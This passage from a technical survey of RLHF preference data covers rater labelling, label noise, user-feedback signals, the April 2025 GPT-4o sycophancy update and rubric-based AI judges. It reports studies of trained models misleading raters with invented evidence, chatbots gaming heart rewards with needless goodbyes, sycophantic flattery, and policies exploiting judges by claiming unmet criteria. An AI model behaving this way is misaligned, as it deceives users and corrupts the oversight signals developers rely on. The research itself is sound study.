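| Two answers likely to be among the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| The comparison with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| The largest gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model, with the large one assumed better | 0.137 | 0.100 |

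Policies trained on pairs with a wide gap in quality did much better than those trained on pairs of two strong answers. Melikidze and colleagues found that 5,000 to 10,000 wide-gap pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. Random pairs were much more competitive for training reward models, probably because they were varied. Choosing wide-gap pairs reduces labeling but not computation, since all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

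*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this, since it reports success with uncertain pairs. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, wrote 16 completions per prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the outcome of every possible pair, and the system requested a label for the pair on which they disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000.

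The two results are compatible if uncertain pairs help train a reward model but work poorly for training a policy directly. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, then trained the policy largely on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring completions. Pair selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, because updating both models as labels arrived also helped. The raters were simulated by a larger reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula, so the labels had none of the errors people make when they tire or resort to judging by length. With human raters, a sensible compromise is to favour uncertain pairs whose completions clearly differ in content.

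### Filtering out superficial differences

Nie and colleagues filter pairs by differences in length and emoji count, among other features. Without such a filter, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length if the answers raters prefer also tend to be longer. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a similar filter that drops any pair in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

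The information formula explains why this works. If two completions are equally long, their difference in length is zero, so the label carries no direct information about length. But for the same reason, the reward model can't learn from the remaining pairs that padding is bad. If it already favors long answers, training on these pairs may leave that bias in place.

The filter can also discard useful comparisons. When a user asks a character for a bedtime story and one reply is only two lines long, raters have a good reason to prefer the longer one. A pair in which a rambling reply loses to a short one is also useful, because it counters a bias toward longer replies. A developer could keep more of these pairs by balancing how often the longer reply wins and loses. With either method, it is worth reading a sample of the discarded pairs and checking whether some kinds of prompt have lost most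 of their data.

Nie and colleagues also compare how often features such as emojis and stock phrases appear in preferred and rejected replies. Emoji use in the characters' replies jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it by changing the annotation guidelines and the data mix.

### Spotting a poor pool

When completions are too alike, their labels are close to random. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, Asghari and colleagues show one pair that means the same thing, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and another that gives a rater a real choice, "positive" and "Neutral." Developers can find pairs that are too alike by measuring the similarity of the completions' embeddings, then sample again or add answers from another model.

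A lack of good answers is harder to see, because raters still choose a winner from every pair. Asking them to also score the winner on an absolute scale exposes the problem. When CharacterFlywheel's raters test whether a character follows its instructions and both replies fail, they write a better reply, which adds a good answer to the pool.

In a mixed pool, the reward model may learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of judging the answer's quality. If a strong model that often uses headings wins most of its comparisons, the reward model will start to give headings high scores. The last row of the table above may be an extreme case of this, since always comparing the same two models gave a good policy but a poor reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of diversity, which is compatible with this explanation. To check for the problem, a developer can train a simple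 classifier to predict which model wrote each completion, then test whether the reward model does much worse when both completions come from the same model.

Finally, as training continues, the policy will write answers unlike any that raters compared. CharacterFlywheel's September 2024 reward model agreed with raters on 72.5% of comparisons in that month's batch of fixed conversations, but only 57.2% in October's. On live chats between raters and characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than chance. Adding the October data raised accuracy on October's fixed conversations to 72.1%. The prompts had also changed, so new answers may not explain the whole drop. Developers can detect such a drop earlier by having raters label a small sample of the policy's answers during training and checking the reward model against those labels.

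## Collecting labels from hired raters

After a developer chooses the pairs, raters decide which completion in each pair is better. The meaning of their labels depends on the guidelines, who the raters are, and how the question is presented in the interface. Raters also make mistakes, and different raters sometimes make the same ones.

### Writing the guidelines

Guidelines define "better" for raters. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave rules for trading these off. In the final tests, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. When labelling the training data, however, raters put helpfulness first, so the reward model learned different priorities from those used in the final tests.

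Early in the project, the team also asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Raters had to guess how someone would use the text, so the team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

The guidelines given to raters can themselves introduce faults into a model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

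OpenAI revised its instructions to raters throughout the project. Meta changed the instructions for CharacterFlywheel as little as possible, and Nie and colleagues say this is why new batches of labels didn't make the reward model worse at predicting old ones. They didn't test changing the instructions more often, but the explanation is plausible, since labels made under different definitions measure different things. A developer who has to change the instructions should at least store the version number with each label.

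*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes detailed guidelines for raters along with 40,476 labelled pairs from Nvidia. The guidelines settle cases that raters might otherwise judge differently. If a user asks how often Spain has won the European football championship, the answer "three times" is out of date, because Spain won again in July 2024. Raters mark that answer down unless it says how recent its information is. They also skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal or financial advice, so a reward model trained only on these labels gets no direct evidence of what makes such advice good.

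### Choosing raters and working with vendors

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked completions and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The team looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. Such screening selects for careful raters, but also for those who share the researchers' views.

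The rating team stayed at about 40 people so that researchers could answer raters' questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, so the team was not representative of users.

HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed them. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge non-English prompts. A group this large covers more subjects than a small one, but its members can't all discuss hard cases with the researchers, so more depends on the written guidelines.

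Buying labels from a vendor also puts the pipeline on a timetable. Lambert describes a small contract, roughly $500,000, that delivers labels in weekly batches for about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the team should expect to throw out more of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If the training code isn't ready by then, the raters keep comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in, and much of the money is wasted.

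### Comparisons, ratings and ties

A rater can compare completions or score each one separately. InstructGPT's raters scored each completion from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about its faults, and then ranked the whole set. Reward models usually learn from the rankings, and developers keep the scores as extra information.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two labelling methods with 51 practising lawyers. For each of 30 legal tasks, a language model wrote answers at three levels of quality, set by its instructions. On some tasks a lawyer scored the answers against criteria written by legal experts, and on others the lawyer picked the better of two answers. Comparisons favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and scores did so 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median scoring took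 4.7.

The better answers were also usually longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Removing that part of the advantage lowers the comparisons' result from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the figure for scoring, although length may have helped the scores too. Some of the association with length may reflect sound judgement, since careful legal work often needs more words.

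Comparisons are a sensible default because raters can make them quickly and they are enough to fit a Bradley–Terry model. But they don't show whether the winning response contained a false claim, which raters can flag with a tick-box.

The interface also must handle close calls. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and even-numbered scales without one. HelpSteer3's scale has six steps, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a separate option for pairs in which neither answer is valid. Its raters also write a sentence or two explaining each choice. They may use a search engine to check facts but not a language model.

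A scale without ties makes raters choose even when they see no difference, so some of their labels are guesses. HelpSteer3 deals with this by averaging several raters' scores. If raters slightly prefer different responses, the average can round to zero, and Wang and colleagues leave those pairs out of reward model training.

How strongly a rater prefers a response is harder to use than which response they prefer. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm preferences, about two steps out of three in either direction. Translated's raters, who handled the multilingual prompts, gave preferences that clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences between responses. If the vendors are the reason, their raters mean different things by "slightly better". Developers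 often avoid the problem by reducing each label to a win or loss.

### Stored conversations and live chats

Raters can judge replies to a stored conversation, or chat with the model themselves and choose between two replies at each turn. With a stored conversation, they have to guess what the user wanted. In a live chat they are the user, so they know what they want, but they may favour replies that agree with them.

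Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that they shouldn't, because their labels would make reward models more sycophantic (more likely to favor telling users what they want to hear) than labels from independent raters would. Separating the two roles is difficult in a live chat, since the conversation can't continue until someone has picked a reply. A developer can still measure the effect by having a second rater judge a sample of the same pairs of replies afterwards and checking whether the first rater chose the agreeable reply more often.

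The conversation usually continues from the reply the rater preferred. When Nie and colleagues compare two versions of a model, they instead pick the reply at random, so that the conversation history doesn't favour the version raters prefer.

Live labels are also harder to predict. By the end of December 2024, CharacterFlywheel's reward model matched 74.6% of the labels on stored conversations and 65.0% of those on live chats. Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to the changing nature of live conversation. Raters' personal tastes may also influence their choices more when the conversation is their own, which would make those choices harder to predict from the text.

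### What agreement measures

To turn the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters into an error rate, suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that each rater independently picks it with the same probability a. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

The solution is a ≈ 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three raters is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 93%.

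Even a perfect reward model would match a single rater's labels only 84% of the time, because the other 16% are wrong. A model that is right with probability q, and whose errors are independent of the rater's, matches a label with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

InstructGPT's reward model matched about 72% of labels from the raters who had supplied its training data, which gives q ≈ 0.83. On these assumptions, it was about as accurate as one rater.

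The assumptions matter a great deal, though. Each case in this table produces 73% agreement:

| What lies behind the 73% | One rater is right | A majority of three is right | A majority of a huge group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent errors on every pair | 84% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| Everyone is right on 46% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Everyone is wrong on 10% of pairs, with equal, independent errors on the rest | 73% | 82% | 90% |

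If raters guess because they can't tell which answer is better, adding more raters doesn't help. If they share a mistake on some pairs, adding more raters helps only with the other pairs. Real data probably mixes these cases, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out the proportions.

The most serious problem is that people may want different things. Suppose that, for every pair, 84% of people really prefer one answer and 16% the other. Two people would agree 73% of the time, as before, even if no one made a mistake. A majority of three would still pick the more popular answer 93% of the time, but the vote would be overruling a minority instead of correcting errors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, labels from that group may deserve more weight.

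High agreement between raters doesn't prove that their labels are good. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters without giving them the screening test, and these raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, more often than the screened raters did.

Quality checks can also raise agreement. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the labels left after filtering. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Three to five raters judge each pair, and Wang and colleagues keep the three labels closest to each other. They drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points. If five raters give −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the filter keeps 2, 2 and 3 and discards the ratings from the two people who preferred the other answer. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of the high figure. Filtering may well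 give a cleaner training set, but a developer should also record agreement before filtering.

A rater may not have a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to decades of research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so they didn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer can find such raters by showing people some of the same pairs again a few days later. Comparing raters with each other isn't enough, because two people with stable views can still disagree.

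### Where to spend repeat labels

Most developers have a fixed budget, so each repeat label means one fewer new pair. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons to save money. Nie and colleagues tested whether this harms the reward model.

CharacterFlywheel took pairs of responses from its user traffic and had three people label each pair. It then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three raters agreed, all labels including conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. It tested each model on both single random labels and unanimous pairs.

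| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seems to have barely improved accuracy when tested on single labels. When tested on unanimous pairs, all three kinds of training data raised accuracy by about four points. Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training on unanimous labels, with a third of the labelling work. A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, showed much the same pattern, with unanimous training data ahead by less than half a point.

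The formula above shows why single labels hide progress. If labels are right with probability a, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2a − 1 points to the measured score. If a is 84%, a real gain of five points raises the measured score by 3.4. If a is 65%, the same gain raises it by only 1.5, which is easy to miss in a small test. During training, by contrast, random errors in different directions largely cancel out over thousands of pairs.

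A team with money for repeat labels should spend it on the test set first, and use single labels on more pairs for training. Nie and colleagues caution that they were measuring engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too.

A test set of only unanimous pairs is easier than real traffic, as the baseline's higher score on it shows, so 71% isn't an estimate of accuracy on all conversations. It also includes any pair on which three raters made the same mistake. The contested pairs are worth keeping as a separate test, since they may show where users want different things.

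### Errors that raters share

Suppose two answers are equally good but one agrees with the user, and raters behave as if agreement added 0.5 to an answer's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the agreeing answer σ(0.5), or about 62%, of the time. The measured rate would typically be within about five percentage points of 62% with 100 labels, and within half a point with 10,000. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the biased rate more precise but doesn't move it closer to the 50% expected from unbiased raters.

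*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided early evidence of this bias. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to describe how the answers in existing human preference data differed, for instance in truthfulness, tone and agreement with the user, and then measured how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, and answers with an authoritative tone were also more likely to be preferred. These correlations can't prove that raters chose an answer because it agreed with the user. But if agreement predicts the labels, a reward model can learn to reward it, whatever the raters' reasons were.

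A later paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describes the bias as a preference for whichever view the user has signalled, rather than for one side of a debate. A developer who only checks whether labels lean left or right would miss it, because the bias favours opposite answers for users with opposite views. A better check is to write the same question from two opposing points of view and see whether raters change their choice of answer.

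*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies showing that people's choices often correlate with answer length, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight bias towards longer answers in the labels. Correcting this bias requires care, because in a 2025 study the paper cites, balancing the data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had favoured the longer answer.

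The reversed pairs in *JudgmentBench* offer a way to measure length bias directly. A developer takes pairs in which one answer is known to be better, rewrites the weaker one to be longer or shorter, and counts how often raters change their minds. The developer can test for confidence bias in the same way, by changing only how certain the answer sounds and keeping the facts fixed. This would be useful because *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be associated with length, so correcting for length alone may leave them in place.

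*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can also produce shared errors by affecting raters' state of mind, and that checks based on agreement won't catch these errors. If a whole team is tired or rushing to meet a quota, for example, its members may all favour the answer that looks complete at a glance. This is a hypothesis rather than a measured effect, but a developer can look for it with little extra work by storing the time and length of each shift with the labels.

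### Answers that raters cannot check

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct has to judge it by how correct it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, even though no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

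*Reward Bias Substitution* summarises the finding that the models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, but training favoured whatever raters approved of, and raters approved of convincing arguments whether or not the answer was correct.

These were small models by current standards, and the time limit made checking harder. But paid raters also have limited time, and as models take on longer and more specialised tasks, raters can check less of the work in a few minutes. Hiring experts brings in more knowledge, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience and their choices still largely tracked the length of the responses.

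HelpSteer3 addresses part of this problem by requiring raters to know the subject and give reasons, and by letting them look things up. These rules don't measure how often raters still accept a wrong answer. To measure that, a developer can mix in pairs that have a known correct answer and a well-written wrong one, and track how often raters prefer the wrong one. The developer needs to replace these test pairs each round with new ones built from the newest policy's mistakes, which may be more convincing because the policy was trained to win approval. If raters often choose the wrong answer, giving them more time per pair or a tool that checks part of the answer will probably help more than adding raters.

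### How noisy is HH-RLHF?

Public preference datasets seldom include several labels per pair, so researchers estimate their error rates indirectly. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has a reputation as one of the noisiest. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate its noise at 39% in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. If that many labels were wrong, they would be only a little more accurate than random labels, which would be wrong about half the time.

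Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's prediction, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples as possibly mislabeled. No person confirmed that these labels were wrong.

HH-RLHF's labels record only which of two answers was better, while Pan and colleagues train models that score one answer at a time. They appear to have split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one, since the training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of examples. If both explanations of the moon landing are good, the loser still gets the label "bad". An accurate classifier would label it "good", and the tool would flag the original label even though the rater had compared the two answers correctly.

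The results for other datasets support this explanation. Estimated noise was between 1% and 6% for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include scores for individual answers, and 48% for SHP, which draws its preferences from online forums. The two datasets built on comparisons had much higher estimated noise than the three with individual scores, so the method may be measuring the type of label as much as its quality.

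*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) gives a lower estimate, about 25%, using a method that keeps the pairs together. The method trains a policy with a version of DPO that gives little weight to labels to which the model assigns very low probability, then uses the model's probabilities to estimate what share of the labels doesn't fit.

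They tested the method by flipping known shares of labels. On film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to 20% noise and then levelled off. With 40% of the labels flipped, the estimate was only 24% under the default setting. Taken alone, this result would mean that the true noise level in HH-RLHF could be much higher than an estimate of 25%. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, the estimates stayed close to the true level even at 40%, but GPT-4 had written the preferred answers in that version, which probably made flipped labels easier to spot.

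Fujisawa and colleagues also read some of the pairs that their method rejected. In many of them, both answers complied with a harmful request that the model should have refused. Neither answer deserved to win, so it is misleading to call the label wrong. Removing the rejected pairs improved the trained policies in GPT-4's evaluations, so these pairs still seem to be poor training data.

The raters agreed with Anthropic's own researchers 63% of the time. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong about 25% of the time, which matches the lower estimate. But close calls or different views of what a good answer is could also produce 63% agreement. A quarter is therefore a reasonable guess at how many of HH-RLHF's labels are unreliable, but the share that are plainly mistaken is probably smaller. To measure that share, several careful people would have to rejudge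 a random sample of pairs, with the option of saying that neither answer is better.

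## Feedback from users and from AI judges

Developers use feedback from users and AI judges to get more than human raters can supply. Users know what they wanted from an answer, while raters usually have to guess, and a popular chat product records millions of users' reactions at almost no extra cost. An AI judge also has to infer what the user wanted, but it costs a small fraction of what a rater does.

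### Training on hearts

Each training example for a user-signal model usually has one reply and a yes-or-no label, such as whether the user left a thumbs-up, with no second reply for comparison. The model is trained to predict the probability u of that reaction, with a loss of −log u when the reaction occurred and −log(1 − u) when it didn't.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of training a policy this way. They worked on Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to longer-term satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. This doesn't show that earning more hearts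 would make users return, because people who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back.

Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The team built a training set of one million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%. The trained model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The two replies generally came from different conversations, though, so some of that accuracy may have come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts.

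The model's scores were good predictors of how new versions of the chatbot would do. For each of ten versions, the team averaged the scores over the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once a policy is trained to maximize it.

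Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. In all three, they gave a helpfulness reward model a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model a weight of 0.3, and they varied the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
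| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts per version, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts and the middle version about 100 more. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.7% to 19%, so it could be very small. The 28% gain is much more certain. It came with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score, which is useful mainly for its direction, because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero.

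The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Many goodbyes are appropriate, so the rise from 0.72% to 2.8% doesn't measure how many were needless. But the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

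Most of the change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful without becoming longer, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, whereas in a weighted sum enough predicted hearts can make up for a less helpful reply.

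### Four biases in user signals

CharacterFlywheel tried five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation. It found four biases that made models of these signals unsafe to train against directly.

Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question that came before it, even when the question was good. Models trained on these ratings therefore favoured wordy answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where people were saying thanks and good night, so the models learned to favour flattery.

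The other two biases come from the conversation rather than the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity. The models also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. Both problems should shrink when a model compares several replies to the same conversation, because the activity and earlier mood are the same for each reply. The preferences for wordiness and flattery remain, because those replies differ in both.

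Nie and colleagues used the models that predict a thumbs-up and whether the user will continue only to rank samples, not for reinforcement learning. The ranking is part of rejection sampling, in which chat models write several replies to a prompt, the reward models score them, and the best reply joins the supervised fine-tuning data if it scores above a threshold. The predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing are extra scores in that ranking.

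The restriction limits how far a bias can move the policy, because the ranking only covers replies that existing models write. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps with a policy that kept changing, so small biases could build up.

Neither approach solves the problem of refusals. Users seldom reward a model for declining a request, even when it should. Han and colleagues filtered such cases out of the heart data but saw little benefit, so they relied on the separate safety reward. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 reactions found in users' next messages. It instead corrected the labels where users had reacted badly to a proper refusal. These few corrections clearly improved the model's results on safety tests.

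### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user feedback was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

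Adding a reward signal can make a flattering answer beat an honest one even if the existing signal stays the same. Suppose the honest answer leads by 0.2 on the primary reward, while the flattering answer leads by 0.8 on predicted thumbs-up feedback. If the developer adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer gains 0.24 and wins. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights. It also hasn't published results from a run without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the damage that signal caused.

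Before release, the model's offline test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

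The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous model version, which took about a day. In its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

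In its longer account, OpenAI promised changes to its release process. It would let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

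More careful feedback from users might not have caught all of this. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) generated about 9,000 replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and looked for replies that endorsed the poster's account of events or moral judgement of others. A majority vote of crowd workers caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. The model endorsed more and offered fewer other ways of seeing the situation when told to act as a close friend than when told to act as a therapist, but the crowd workers found the two styles about equally helpful. The posters themselves, who did not rate the replies, might have found endorsement even harder to notice.

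### What users write back

A message like "that deletes every account, not just the inactive ones" gives far more information than a thumbs-down. Such messages are common in chat logs, but the evidence on training with them is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' complaints improved models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

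In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the tests were partly to blame. They planted errors in good answers, then had models revise each answer with and without a user's complaint. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the complaint and 43% without it. A larger model fixed 96% with it and 86% without it. On real conversations, the gains were 27 percentage points for the small model and 19 for the large one.

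A strong AI judge then compared the two revisions in the cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the fault. In real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time when the large model wrote the revisions and 54% when the small model did, with ties allowed. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that users' complaints were nearly useless.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because another AI judge decided whether each fault was fixed, and its agreement with human checks was low (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). But the judge also failed on planted errors, picking the fixed answer only 55% of the time for the large model. When the large model was the judge, it did worse on errors it hadn't been able to fix without help. A judge may therefore be weakest on the answers where a user's complaint is most valuable.

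Not every complaint should change the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Their filter kept just under half the complaints as relevant to anyone asking the same question. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and skipping unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. It also notes that later actions, such as returning an item, can reveal a fault the user missed at the time.

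A product can also ask users which of two answers is better, which yields ordinary preference pairs. Users are unsupervised and may click carelessly, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is and keeps only the attentive users' labels. This removes careless clicks but not a preference for flattering answers, which attentive users may also have.

### Judging by written principles

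Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, gave an AI judge a list of written principles. To label a pair of answers for harmlessness, a language model read the conversation, both answers and one of the principles, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. The preference model then learned from these labels and from human labels for helpfulness. Anyone could read the principles, and the developer could revise one and relabel the data without retraining a team of raters.

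General principles say little about what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. A rubric is more specific: it lists criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

A rubric for the moon-landing prompt might require the answer to say people landed on the Moon (weight 1.0), use words a six-year-old knows (1.0), contain no false claims (0.9) and compare the journey to something familiar (0.3). The Apollo answer meets the first and third criteria, so it scores 1.9/3.2, or 0.59. The rocket answer misses only the comparison and scores 0.91.

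Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, then used the rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. In the best version, a judge read the rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up the criteria's weights. That policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on the medical test HealthBench than one trained on a judge's 1-to-10 score without a rubric. A single generic rubric for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

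Reference answers account for part of the gain. In a smaller experiment, training with plain scores reached 23.9%, and training with scores from a judge that saw a reference answer reached 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached 32.0%, and rubrics written from one reached 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%). So a rubric still helps when no good reference answer exists, but less. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, which may have inflated all the gains. The relative gain was smaller, up to 7%, on multiple-choice science questions, where the judge's preferences matter little.

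### How policies exploit a judge

A policy can learn to get credit from an AI judge for rubric criteria it hasn't met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak judge and a strong one. Every 25 steps, they used three frontier models to check the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. In the medical domain, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

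Both judges failed in similar ways. In a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted just one. Splitting such criteria should help, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

A strong judge can't make up for a poor rubric. When frontier models compared a policy trained with a strong judge to the model from before training, they preferred the trained policy if they used the rubrics, but the earlier model if they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less correct, less concise and less relevant. A developer can check for this problem by having people or models compare some answers without seeing the rubric.

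Policies also learn to include claims in their responses that they have met the judge's criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found enough such claims in its training runs to regrade 3,082 responses, with an instruction not to reward the claims alone. At one checkpoint, the judge had given full marks to all eight answers on 41.2% of prompts. When all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them, so a large share of prompts with only perfect scores is a useful warning.

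### How well judges agree with experts

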